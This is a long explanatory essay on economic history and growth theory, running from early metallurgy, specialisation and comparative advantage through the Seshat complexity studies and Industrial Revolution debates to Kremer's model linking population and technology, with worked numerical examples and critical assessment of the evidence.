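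Childe turned the scheme into an explanation by arguing that smiths had to work full time, so farmers had to feed them, and that villages gave up their independence when they came to rely on smiths and distant ores. His argument fits bronze better than copper. Radivojević and Roberts (2021) argue in *Early Balkan Metallurgy* that metal production in the Balkans reflected how communities organised themselves and cooperated, and was not the basis for the rise of elites. *The Rise of Metallurgy in Eurasia* likewise describes the earliest metallurgy as a common, communal craft.

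Even the tin supply didn't necessarily require full-time specialists. Around AD 1200, about 6,000 people in south-west England, most of them part-time farmers, produced about 400 tonnes of tin a year with methods much like those of the Bronze Age. Childe himself seems to have recognized that metal wasn't essential to cities. In 1950 he listed ten features of the earliest cities, including writing, taxes and full-time specialists, but not metal.

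Childe also thought that cheap iron had made metal tools and weapons available to ordinary people. Erb-Satullo (2019) warns against using such consequences to explain why people first adopted iron. The earliest iron objects were made from meteorites and were worth more than gold, and plain iron is softer than well-hammered bronze. The first people to smelt iron could not have known it would one day be cheap.

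## Specialisation and exchange

The full-time smiths Childe described ate food that farmers grew, and the farmers used tools that the smiths made. This is specialisation, a division of work in which people do different tasks and depend on one another's output. It lets people produce more than they could alone, but it also requires them to coordinate their work.

### Practice, time and knowledge

In 1776 Adam Smith described a small pin workshop where one man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about 18 operations. According to Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor*, which reproduces the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, ten men made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could not have made 20, and perhaps not even one.

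On these figures, each man was at least 240 times as productive, but this overstates the effect of dividing the work, because Smith compares trained men who had some machinery with a man who had never learned the trade. His figures for nails isolate the effect of practice better, since each nailer did every step himself. A smith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones a day, and a smith who sometimes made them could make 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work could make over 2,300. Constant practice therefore made people two to three times as fast as occasional practice did, and roughly ten times as fast as they would be with none.

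Specialists also save time. A country weaver who kept a small farm had to walk between his loom and his field, and Smith thought the weaver took a while to settle into the work after each change. The third gain Smith described was machinery, because people who do one task all day are more likely to think of a device for it. He tells of a boy whose job was to open and close a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine, which then opened and closed the valve while he played.

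Specialisation also lets a group hold more knowledge than any one member could learn. If one villager studies medicinal plants and another learns to build boats, the village has both skills, although neither person had time to master both. Smith mentions this advantage only in passing, when he discusses scholars who divide up the sciences.

### Comparative advantage

People can also gain from exchange without getting better at anything. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that this is true even if one side is better at every task. Suppose Ada and Ben each work 12 hours. Ada needs 1 hour to catch a fish and 2 hours to make a basket, while Ben needs 6 hours for a fish and 3 for a basket.

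| | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each spends half the time on each task | 6 fish, 3 baskets | 1 fish, 2 baskets | 7 fish, 5 baskets |
| Ben makes only baskets, Ada mostly fishes | 10 fish, 1 basket | 4 baskets | 10 fish, 5 baskets |
| Ben swaps 2 baskets for 2 fish | 8 fish, 3 baskets | 2 fish, 2 baskets | 10 fish, 5 baskets |

Suppose Ada could catch two fish in the time she takes to make a basket, while Ben could catch only half a fish in the time he takes. Ben therefore has a comparative advantage in baskets, although Ada makes them faster. If Ben specialises in baskets and trades some to Ada for fish, both end up with as many baskets as before and more fish.

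This gain depends on people being different. If Ada and Ben had the same abilities, they would gain from trade only if practice made them faster. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994) assume that all workers start out identical. They believe that specialisation produces most of the differences between workers, but they don't test this. A small initial difference could also decide who takes up which occupation, and practice would then widen that difference.

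### How many specialists does a product need?

In 2009 the British design student Thomas Thwaites set out to build an electric toaster from raw materials. The model he copied cost less than £4 and had about 400 parts. He spent nine months and well over £1,000, fetched ore from mines, and smelted iron in a microwave oven. When he plugged his toaster into the mains, it burned out within seconds.

Thwaites had less than a year to learn several trades, so his failure doesn't show how many people a toaster requires. But he also had a lot of help, since other people had made the microwave oven and supplied the electricity. Even much simpler products need many trades. Smith lists ten kinds of worker needed to make a shepherd's shears, including miners, charcoal burners, bricklayers and millwrights.

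We can estimate how many specialists a product needs from how much learning it requires. If each person can spend 10 years learning, a product that requires 500 years of learning in total needs at least 50 people. The number of possible pairs among *n* people is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows much faster than *n*.

| Learning the product needs | Specialists | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5 | 10 |
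| 500 years | 50 | 1,225 |
| 5,000 years | 500 | 124,750 |

Ten times as much knowledge needs ten times as many specialists, who form about a hundred times as many pairs. But most of these pairs never have to deal with each other. In a pin workshop, the man who cuts the wire mainly needs to agree with the men before and after him. If 500 specialists split into ten groups of 50, and only the group leaders deal with other groups, the number of pairs who deal with each other falls from 124,750 to 12,295.

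Prices can further reduce the need for contact. Becker and Murphy credit the economist Friedrich Hayek with the point that prices let people use knowledge that no single person has. A shepherd can decide whether to buy new shears by looking at the price, without knowing that a mine has flooded and made iron scarce.

### What limits specialisation

Smith thought the main limit on specialisation was the size of the market. His pin workshop would make 14.4 million pins in a year of 300 working days. If each household bought 100 pins a year, the workshop would need 144,000 households to sell them all. A remote village could not keep ten pin-makers busy, so its blacksmith would have to make pins, nails and horseshoes.

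According to Becker and Murphy, the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market does. A team of specialists can include people in different firms, such as a carmaker and the supplier of its doors. In larger teams, members can shirk more easily, and one specialist can hold up everyone else by demanding more money. Messages get lost, and a missing part can stop all the work. These costs are lower where people trust each other and courts enforce contracts.

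In a simple version of their model, each member of a team of *n* people produces *K*√*n*, where *K* depends on how much people know, and loses *cn* to coordination. Net output per person is

*K*√*n* − *cn*

and is highest when *n* = (*K*/2*c*)².

| | Best team size | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|
| *K* = 10, *c* = 1 | 25 | 25 |
| The same, but only 9 people in the market | 9 | 21 |
| Coordination costs halved (*c* = 0.5) | 100 | 50 |
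| Effect of knowledge doubled (*K* = 20) | 100 | 100 |

The size of the market limits team size only in the second row. In the other rows, people could form larger teams but would lose more to coordination than they would gain.

Children's doctors illustrate the trade-off. Most don't specialise in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Cancer and liver disease are exceptions, since treating them takes so much knowledge that the extra visits are worthwhile. As medical knowledge grew, the share of American doctors who specialised rose from at most 15 per cent in the nineteenth century to over 75 per cent in the late twentieth.

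Becker and Murphy also ask why England's pin factories didn't merge and divide the work further. Pins were cheap to ship, so the factories should have merged if market size were the only limit. But Becker and Murphy acknowledge that the factories may have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets. Similarly, cities may have more specialists because they have more customers or because specialists who live close together can coordinate more easily. These examples show that coordination costs matter, but not that they usually matter more than market size.

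Specialisation can also feed back into knowledge. People who produce more can support more learning, which makes larger teams worthwhile, which raises output again. In the simple version above, the best output per person rises with the square of *K*. Suppose that doubling people's knowledge raises *K* by 30 per cent. Output then rises by only 69 per cent, so each round of learning brings a smaller return and growth eventually stops. If doubling knowledge raises *K* by 50 per cent, output rises by 125 per cent and growth keeps speeding up. The threshold between these two outcomes is a rise in *K* of about 41 per cent, but it would be 100 per cent if teams couldn't grow.

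Specialisation could therefore help an economy cross a threshold, in the sense of a critical value. We can't tell from the model which side of the threshold any real economy was on. Easier coordination alone wouldn't take an economy across it, because in the model it raises output without changing how strongly output responds to knowledge.

### Did trade defeat the Neanderthals?

Exchange may have mattered long before workshops existed. *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005) proposes that trade helped *Homo sapiens* outcompete the Neanderthals, who vanished about 40,000 years ago. Trade would have let the best hunters concentrate on hunting while others did other work (*Did Free Trade Kill Off the Neanderthals?*, History News Network, 2005).

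The two species hunted many of the same animals, so better hunting by one left less for the other. Suppose Neanderthals could live in a valley as long as it held at least 100 deer, while humans, who were individually worse hunters, needed 120. Neanderthals could then hunt the herd down to a size that would starve the humans. But if some humans specialised in hunting, and the humans then needed only 80 deer, they could outlast the Neanderthals.

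The argument shows how trade could have mattered, but it explains what happened only if humans traded much more than Neanderthals did. According to Newswise, the economists' evidence is that the people of the Aurignacian and Gravettian cultures brought in raw materials from far away, while Neanderthal technology hardly changed for thousands of years. The Gravettian is a poor comparison, because it began only after the Neanderthals had gone. *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe* cites genetic data showing that Gravettian populations were connected across the continent, but by then humans had had thousands of years to develop new habits.

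In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) made a fairer comparison, between Neanderthals and the modern humans living in Africa and south-west Asia at the same time. They found no significant difference in how far the two groups moved stone. Neanderthal tools also varied by region and changed over time, and by 200,000 years ago Neanderthals could make glue by heating birch bark without air.

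Transported stone is weak evidence of trade because it is almost impossible to tell whether people exchanged it or fetched it themselves. *Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers* reports that toolmakers in Kenya carried stone up to 13 kilometres at least 2.6 million years ago. Treating distance as proof of trade would mean accepting that some of the earliest known toolmakers traded. *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian* finds that even in the Aurignacian, people used most stone in the area where they had collected it, though in some regions stone also often moved between areas.

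Neanderthals would have had few trading partners if they lived in isolated groups, as some in the Altai Mountains of Siberia seem to have done. But Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, 2026) studied DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France and found no sign of the mating between close relatives seen in the Altai. They conclude that these Neanderthals lived in larger or better-connected groups. This weakens one reason for thinking that Neanderthals couldn't trade, but it doesn't show that they did, because people can find mates in other groups without trading goods.

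Trade also isn't needed to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* shows how modern humans, arriving in repeated small migrations, could have absorbed a much smaller Neanderthal population through interbreeding. People outside Africa still carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, so the two groups certainly interbred. However, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in the Neanderthals they studied, though one might expect to find some if this process had been well under way in north-western Europe. The cause remains uncertain, but the archaeological evidence gives little support to the claim that only one of the two species traded.

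### Specialists in cities and states

Specialisation is much easier to see after cities appeared. Carmel places the first intricate division of labour in the city-states of Mesopotamia, where people could no longer easily live apart from the society around them. Rulers there could feed scribes, soldiers and priests with grain collected as tax.

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used the Seshat database to find out whether such changes went together elsewhere. They chose 30 places around the world, including some where states arose early and some where they arose late, and recorded at hundred-year intervals which polity controlled each place. They then combined 51 variables into nine measures. Three concern size, and the others are levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

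Turchin and colleagues found that all nine measures rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88. They had expected to need two dimensions to describe the results, one for size and hierarchy and the other for everything else, but a single weighted average of the nine captured most of the variation. Shin and colleagues later used this average as their first axis.

They also tested whether the pattern held across continents. They used all but one world region to work out how the measures were related, then predicted each measure for the polities in the remaining region. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median score ranged from 0.91 in North America to 0.08 in South-East Asia. Scores tended to be lowest in regions with few polities.

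The government measure comes closest to specialisation, since it includes full-time soldiers, officers, priests, bureaucrats and judges. None of the nine measures counts potters, weavers or merchants. The study is therefore good evidence that larger states had more specialised officials, but much weaker evidence about crafts and trade. It also doesn't show whether officials made growth possible or growth created work for them.

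A single average can also hide the order of events. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with points along a gentle wave, where a straight line through the middle accounts for 98 per cent of the variation but misses every rise and fall. They therefore also looked at the second dimension, and found their Scale Threshold and Information Threshold.

The difficulty of coordination plausibly explains these thresholds. A larger polity has more taxpayers, officials and soldiers to keep track of, so growth becomes difficult until writing and money make the task easier. Japan's Kansai region fits this explanation well. Around AD 400 its rulers were extending their contacts into Korea and trying to establish regular communication. The region crossed the Information Threshold by AD 500, as the elite moved towards registering commoners, and had a national treasury by 600. The ruling clan also gained substantial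 territory during these two centuries.

The Inca region around Cuzco fits less well. It is the only American region in the sample to cross the Information Threshold, but it had a very low score for information relative to size when it did. Khipus may have served some of the purposes of writing, but Cuzco's case suggests that the threshold is not a strict requirement. Shin and colleagues think that a lack of animals to carry people and heavy loads kept most American polities small, so they had less need for writing. The sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, which would be the best American tests.

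### War, farming and missing data

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), also by Turchin and co-authors, tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible reasons why polities became more complex. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time*, the researchers measured farming productivity in tons of the main starchy crop per hectare. They used military technology to indicate how intense conflict between societies was.

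*Rise of the war machines* finds that a polity's size and quality of government did little to predict its military technology. World population, contact between regions, ironworking and horse riding predicted it much better. This counts against the idea that large states were better at developing weapons. War could also explain why specialisation spread, since a polity that could support professional soldiers and supply them with weapons would tend to defeat one that couldn't.

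The result for farming is less secure. Opie and Atkinson, using different data, found that intensive farming was as likely to result from states as to cause them. Choosing the best of 100,000 combinations also raises the risk that the chosen one partly fits chance patterns in the data.

Many critics doubt the data themselves. A 2019 paper in *Nature* used Seshat to argue that belief in moralising gods came after complex societies. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reports that Beheim and colleagues found that most of the relevant data points were missing, and that the original researchers had treated missing evidence of this belief as evidence that it was absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the *Nature* paper was retracted in 2021.

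The 2018 study avoided this mistake by filling gaps with a range of plausible values, and reports that its results held under many different assumptions. This method still relies on the missing values resembling the known ones, which may not be true for societies that left few records.

Other critics question how researchers turn history into numbers. *Coding culture* (Slingerland, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) calls for common standards for handling the special difficulties of cultural data. Historians also worry that a code for "bureaucrat" may cover very different jobs in Egypt and China. The Seshat team replies that specialists in each region help with the coding, and that the database records uncertainty and disagreement. Turchin replies more broadly that populations can behave regularly even if individuals are unpredictable, much as a gas obeys simple laws although its molecules move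 chaotically. That answers the complaint that history is too irregular for such methods, but some of the codes may still be wrong.

*The two types of society* applied a different statistical method to the Seshat data and largely reproduced the earlier findings. The main patterns therefore don't depend on one method, but any errors in how the data were coded would have affected both analyses.

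## Capital, useful knowledge and the Industrial Revolution

By 1700 Britain and Sweden had specialised craftsmen, long-distance trade and professional officials, but little lasting growth in income. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) shows that income per person in both countries rose and fell between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, with almost no overall growth. Over the past 200 years it has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 47 years.

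Capital is one possible explanation, meaning produced goods that help to produce more, such as looms, canals and steam engines. Britain had far more of these in 1850 than in 1700. This accumulation may be what made people richer, or it may have happened because they had learned how to make better machines.

### Why saving alone runs out

People build capital by consuming less than they produce. If the number of workers and their knowledge stay the same, each addition to capital raises output less than the one before. A weaver's first loom lets her make cloth, but a second is useful mainly while the first is being repaired. Looms also wear out, so a larger stock takes more work and materials to maintain.

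The economist Robert Solow built a model of growth around these two facts in 1956. In a simple version, without population growth or new technology, income per person is

*y* = *Ak*^α

where *k* is capital per person, *A* stands for technology and α is the capital share. If α is one third, 1 per cent more capital raises income by about a third of 1 per cent. People save a share *s* of their income each year and a share δ of their capital wears out, so capital per person changes by

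*sy* − δ*k*

Capital stops growing when saving just replaces what wears out. Long-run income is then proportional to *s*^(α/(1−α)), where *s* is the saving rate. This is the square root of *s* when α is one third, so doubling the saving rate multiplies long-run income by √2, an increase of about 41 per cent.

For example, suppose each person has capital worth 200, earns 100 a year and saves 10 per cent of that income. If 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year, the 10 saved replaces the 10 lost. Now suppose everyone starts saving 20 per cent.

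| Years after saving doubles | Capital per person | Income per person | Income growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 392 | 125 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 487 | 135 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 551 | 140 | 0.03% |
| Long run | 566 | 141 | 0% |

People end up with nearly three times as much capital but only 41 per cent more income, and growth returns to zero. Even if they could save everything they earned, income would level off at about 316.

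This result depends on diminishing returns. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, describes another model in which output is proportional to capital. With the numbers above, doubling the saving rate in that model would permanently raise growth from zero to 5 per cent a year. That might be realistic if machines could replace all labour, but in the eighteenth century weavers still had to operate the looms.

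### Ideas that many people can use at once

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer pointed out that ideas differ from capital because any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. Economists call such goods nonrival. One of his favourite examples was oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and salts that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Any number of parents can use the recipe at once, although each child needs their own sugar and salt.

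Jones compares a computer with the code for the first spreadsheet. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code can help any number of workers. Similarly, a firm that wants to double its production of an antibiotic can build a second laboratory and hire more chemists, but doesn't have to discover the drug again. If it also finds a better method, it can use it in both laboratories and more than double its output. Income per person can therefore keep rising as the total stock of ideas grows, whereas capital raises it only by growing faster than the number of workers.

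Ideas still have to reach people who can use them. The Romans' successors forgot how to make concrete, much as Tasmanians stopped making bone tools. New ideas may also be getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort was rising substantially while its productivity was falling sharply.

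Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips have kept improving at a steady percentage rate only because far more people work on them.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to expect steady percentage growth. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling will add about 32 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by added density, each researcher achieves far more than in the 1970s. But economists measure growth in percentages, and by that measure Bloom and colleagues are right that a constant number of researchers would not have been enough to keep growth steady.

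### Creative destruction

Ideas can make society richer without rewarding the people who come up with them. If a firm pays its workers and the owners of its machines the full value of what each adds to output, it has nothing left to pay for the idea behind the product. Inventors therefore need a patent or some other advantage that lets them charge more than their costs for a while.

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a model around these temporary profits. The firm with the best product makes money until a rival invents a better one and takes its customers. Economists call this creative destruction, because each innovation makes an older product obsolete. Firms invest in research hoping to take the lead. But the more they all invest, the sooner each leader can expect to lose its place, which makes leading less profitable. The balance between these effects determines how fast the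 economy grows.

This process can produce too much research or too little. Suppose an engine-maker earns £10 million a year and a rival invents an engine worth only £1 million a year more to customers. If the rival captures most of the old firm's profit, it gains far more than society does, so it may spend too much on research. But later inventors may build on the new engine long after the rival has lost its lead, and the rival earns nothing from their work. Governments have a reason to subsidise research only if this second effect is larger, and which effect is larger varies between industries.

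The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded Aghion and Howitt half of that year's economics prize for this theory. The economic historian Joel Mokyr received the other half for identifying what made sustained technological progress possible. Mokyr's work complements theirs because their model starts with an economy that already has patents, research and financial markets, so it helps explain how growth continues but not why it began in Britain.

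### High wages and cheap coal

Robert Allen, another economic historian, argues that the British invented labour-saving machines because their labour was expensive and their energy was cheap. Suppose a spinning machine costs 100 pence a year and saves 20 days of work. It pays for itself where spinners earn 6 pence a day, but not where they earn 4. Inventors have little reason to develop the machine where nobody can use it profitably.

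Allen's best evidence is a comparison of what workers could buy. *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2013) divides building labourers' earnings by the cost of keeping a family at bare subsistence, mostly on cheap grain. Between 1700 and 1760, labourers earned about three times this cost in London, twice this cost elsewhere in southern England, and one and a half times in northern England. Labourers in northern Italy earned barely enough to cover it. In the 1780s, a woman who spun all day could buy about a third more in England than in France.

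Humphries and Schneider (2020), in *Losing the thread*, dispute that spinners shared in these high wages. They compiled a long series of hand spinners' earnings and use it to challenge the claim that high wages led people to mechanise spinning. Allen had already criticised their data in *Spinning their Wheels* (2018). Much of it came from charities and spinning schools, whose workers were probably slower than average, and most of the other records don't show how many hours people worked. Recorded earnings in the 1750s ranged from 0.2 to 16 pence a day, which surely reflects differences in hours as well as pay. But Allen also has to make an assumption about hours, and he assumes that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time.

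A greater difficulty for Allen is that English industry grew where wages were low. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared England's 41 counties and found that textile manufacturing expanded in the poorer north while the high-wage south lost industry. They estimate that a county with 10 per cent higher wages in the 1760s had a 44 per cent smaller share of its men working in textiles in 1831. Being close to coal made no difference to textiles, because early textile machinery used little steam power.

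Allen's theory compares countries, so it might explain why the British invented the machines even if factories then opened where English labour was cheapest. Kelly and colleagues answer that English labourers did more work in a day than French ones, and that French wages were no lower after adjusting for this. A manufacturer deciding whether to buy a machine cares about the cost of getting the work done, so high daily wages alone wouldn't give him a reason to buy one.

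### Science and craft

Mokyr distinguishes between knowing that a technique works and knowing why. For most of history, craftsmen had recipes without explanations, which made it hard to improve on them or to recognise a hopeless project such as a perpetual motion machine. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to emphasise careful measurement and repeatable experiments more. Mokyr argues that science and craft then began to improve each other. For instance, research on air pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine.

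People also needed the skill to turn a design into a working machine. In the 1790s a Frenchman named Senot designed a lathe for cutting screws, a few years before the English engineer Henry Maudslay made one. Nobody built Senot's lathe, but Maudslay founded a successful business and trained many of the next generation's best engineers. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, attributes Britain's lead largely to its having more and better artisans than other countries. He estimates that the most skilled made up roughly 2 per cent of the workforce.

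Watchmaking shows how such skills could carry over into new industries. The real price of English watches fell by about 1.3 per cent a year between 1685 and 1810, or roughly 80 per cent in total, as watchmakers divided up the work and gained experience. Early spinning machines needed accurate gears and rollers, so mill owners advertised for watchmakers. When one textile mill took out insurance in 1799, it valued its machinery, which it called "clockmaker's work", at £950 and its power equipment at £350.

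The comparison of counties is the strongest evidence for this account. Kelly and colleagues estimated each county's earlier supply of skill from the 1851 census by counting the mechanics and toolmakers among men aged 60 and over who were born there. Most of these men would have trained in the 1790s. A county with 10 per cent more of them had a textile share about 21 per cent larger. Skill, low wages and access to markets together explained 70 per cent of the variation between counties.

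Textile mills might have attracted mechanics, rather than mechanics attracting mills. To test this, Kelly and colleagues used the cost of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before the new machines spread, because training should have been cheaper where skilled metalworkers were already common. The estimated effect of skill hardly changed.

But this evidence supports the role of craft much more strongly than that of science. Mokyr accepts that scientific knowledge had limited practical use before 1800 and that many leading inventors came from modest craft backgrounds. The exchange between science and craft may therefore better explain why growth continued through the nineteenth century than why it began.

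### Institutions and property rights

Douglass North and Barry Weingast emphasised the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which Parliament had much more control over the Crown. People have more reason to invest if a king can't seize their property or refuse to repay his debts. Their best evidence is that within a few decades the government could borrow far more, and at lower interest rates.

The main objection is that growth seems to have started too early. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimated English productivity from wages and population. When the Black Death and later plagues halved the population, each remaining worker had more land and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell. By 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had barely changed. Both then began to rise together,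 as they should if people were becoming more productive.

Bouscasse and colleagues date the change to about 1600, nearly a century before the Glorious Revolution. They estimate that productivity grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The result depends on reconstructed wages and population, but the date stayed much the same when they used other wage series.

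Political reform could still have helped growth to continue. Mokyr thinks Parliament made it harder for privileged groups to block new technology, because opposing interests could negotiate there. English guilds had also become weak by the late seventeenth century, so apprentices could move more easily into trades that needed them. But to explain the first rise in productivity, historians need an earlier cause, such as printing, the Reformation or the expansion of trade.

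### Colonial trade and slavery

Between 1701 and 1807, British ships carried more than 2.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that profits from slavery and related trade paid for much of British industry. Some investors certainly had ties to both slavery and industry. Eight of the 15 founders of a large cotton works in Bristol appear in the records of the compensation that Britain paid to slaveholders after abolishing slavery in 1833.

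In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (2023), Heblich, Redding and Voth used these records to test whether slavery wealth helped industry to grow. Places with more slaveholders might have industrialised anyway, so the researchers looked for differences in wealth that arose by chance. Bad weather made some voyages longer, and more of the enslaved people on board died as water ran out and disease spread. Traders made less money from those voyages and were less likely to stay in the business. The researchers then compared the places in Britain where the traders' families came from. Places whose traders had been luckier with the weather had more slavery wealth by 1833, and this wealth led to less employment in farming, more in manufacturing, and more cotton mills.

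This is strong evidence that slavery helped determine where industry grew. Heblich and colleagues estimated the effect on Britain as a whole using a model in which slaveholders invested part of their wealth near home. The model implies that slavery raised national income by 3.5 per cent by 1833, about as much as a decade of growth at the time. In the places most involved, the increase was more than 40 per cent.

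Mokyr objects that several European countries took part in the Atlantic trade, but only Britain began an industrial revolution. The size of the national estimate supports him. An extra 3.5 per cent is a large gain from other people's forced labour, but it can't account for two centuries of growth.

### Population and schooling

In *Unified Growth Theory* (2011), the economist Oded Galor explains the escape from the Malthusian economy through education. A growing population produces more ideas, and technology eventually changes so fast that educated workers earn much more than others. Parents then have fewer children and educate each for longer. Once population growth stops absorbing the gains from technology, income per person can keep rising. The best evidence is that birth rates fell in most industrial countries as schooling expanded, mainly from the late nineteenth century.

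This was too late to explain the first factories. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that average schooling in Britain rose little or not at all during the Industrial Revolution, and they found that literacy didn't predict which counties industrialised. Apprentices learned the most useful skills from their masters. This is compatible with Galor's theory, in which schooling plays a major role only in the later stages of industrialisation.

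Population growth may also have been less of an obstacle than the theory suggests. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling incomes in pre-industrial England would have raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. A few centuries of modest progress could therefore keep wages well above their old level even if births didn't fall. Education and smaller families probably did more to sustain growth than to start it.

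### Was capital a cause or a channel?

Capital was mainly a channel through which new knowledge raised output. Suppose new ideas raise *A* by 1 per cent a year in Solow's model, with a capital share of one third. Income then grows by 1.5 per cent a year in the long run, because people save part of their extra income and invest it in more machines. An economist who measured each contribution separately would attribute a third of this growth to capital. But if new ideas stopped, investment would soon do little more than replace worn-out machines, and growth would end.

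The English evidence also suggests that a shortage of savings was not the main obstacle. Kelly and colleagues found that counties with more banks were no more likely to industrialise. What changed was how much people could do with additional capital. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates imply the following effects of doubling one input while the others stay the same:

| Input doubled | Rise in output before 1760 | Rise in output in 1860 |
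|---|---|---|
| Land | 45% | 22% |
| Capital | 17% | 27% |
| Labour | 17% | 28% |

Coal and steam made production less dependent on land, so extra machines and workers became more useful. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 5 per cent a decade after 1800, but their estimate rises to 16 per cent if they assume that land stayed as important as before. Capital accumulation therefore contributed a good deal to industrial growth, but mostly because new technology had made it worthwhile.

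Capital was still necessary, since a better steam engine design was no use until someone paid to build it. Investment could also lead to new knowledge. By the 1820s, demand for textile machinery had made Manchester the world centre of machine-tool development, and its engineers later used the same skills to build locomotives.

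## Long-run growth and the feedback between people and ideas

A world with more people should progress faster, because it has more potential inventors and everyone can use the same inventions. For most of history, better methods also led to more people. Kremer (1993) combined these two relationships in *Population Growth and Technological Change* to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years.

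If growth sped up smoothly in this way, neither farming nor industry was a threshold in the sense of a lasting jump in the growth rate. Hanson's growth modes imply that both were.

### From people to ideas and back

Kremer assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. If *p* is the population and *g* is how inventive each person is, technology grows at the rate *gp*.

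He also assumes a Malthusian economy with a fixed amount of land. Extra people crowd the land, so each of them produces less. If land's share of output is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, 3 per cent more people lower output per person by about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in technology can therefore support about 3 per cent more people at the old level of income, so population grows three times as fast as technology:

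growth rate of population = 3*gp*

Suppose a million people on an island improve their methods by 1 per cent a century. As a result, their population grows by 3 per cent a century. Once there are 2 million of them, their methods improve by 2 per cent a century and their population grows by 6 per cent.

The rule applies to the whole population that shares ideas, not to each country separately. Kremer points out that Belgium was richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because Belgians could use technology from the rest of the world.

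Kremer tested the rule on estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year in the 190,000 years before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until AD 1, and by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Annual growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. When he modelled growth as proportional to a power of population, the best-fitting power was between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the method and on whether he included the years after 1960.

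The rule works less well over shorter periods. By Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.12 per cent a year in the thousand years before AD 1 but only 0.04 per cent in the thousand years after, although the population was larger. Kremer treats setbacks such as the decline of the Roman Empire and the Black Death as random shocks that average out in the long run.

Technological progress might also have sped up because each invention made the next one easier, regardless of how many people there were. Kremer calculates that this explanation could fit the population figures only if technology improved eight times as fast after each doubling. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its rate of improvement.

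### Five landmasses

World population provides only one series of data, so Kremer also looked for places that had developed separately. When the last Ice Age ended, rising seas cut off nearly all contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If people in all five places started with similar technology and population density, the larger places had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

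| Around 1500 | Land, million km² | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | Much smaller | None | 0 |

Kremer ranks the technology of the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island in the same order as their size. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had an even simpler toolkit. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four places where people survived and 1 in 120 for all five.

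These odds make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the landmasses differed in more than size and five cases are too few to separate the possible causes. A larger landmass usually has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so Diamond's explanation for farming predicts much the same ranking. People had also lived in the Americas for a much shorter time than in Africa. The group on Flinders Island was so small that drought or disease could have wiped it out, whatever tools it had, and Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes its end as mysterious.

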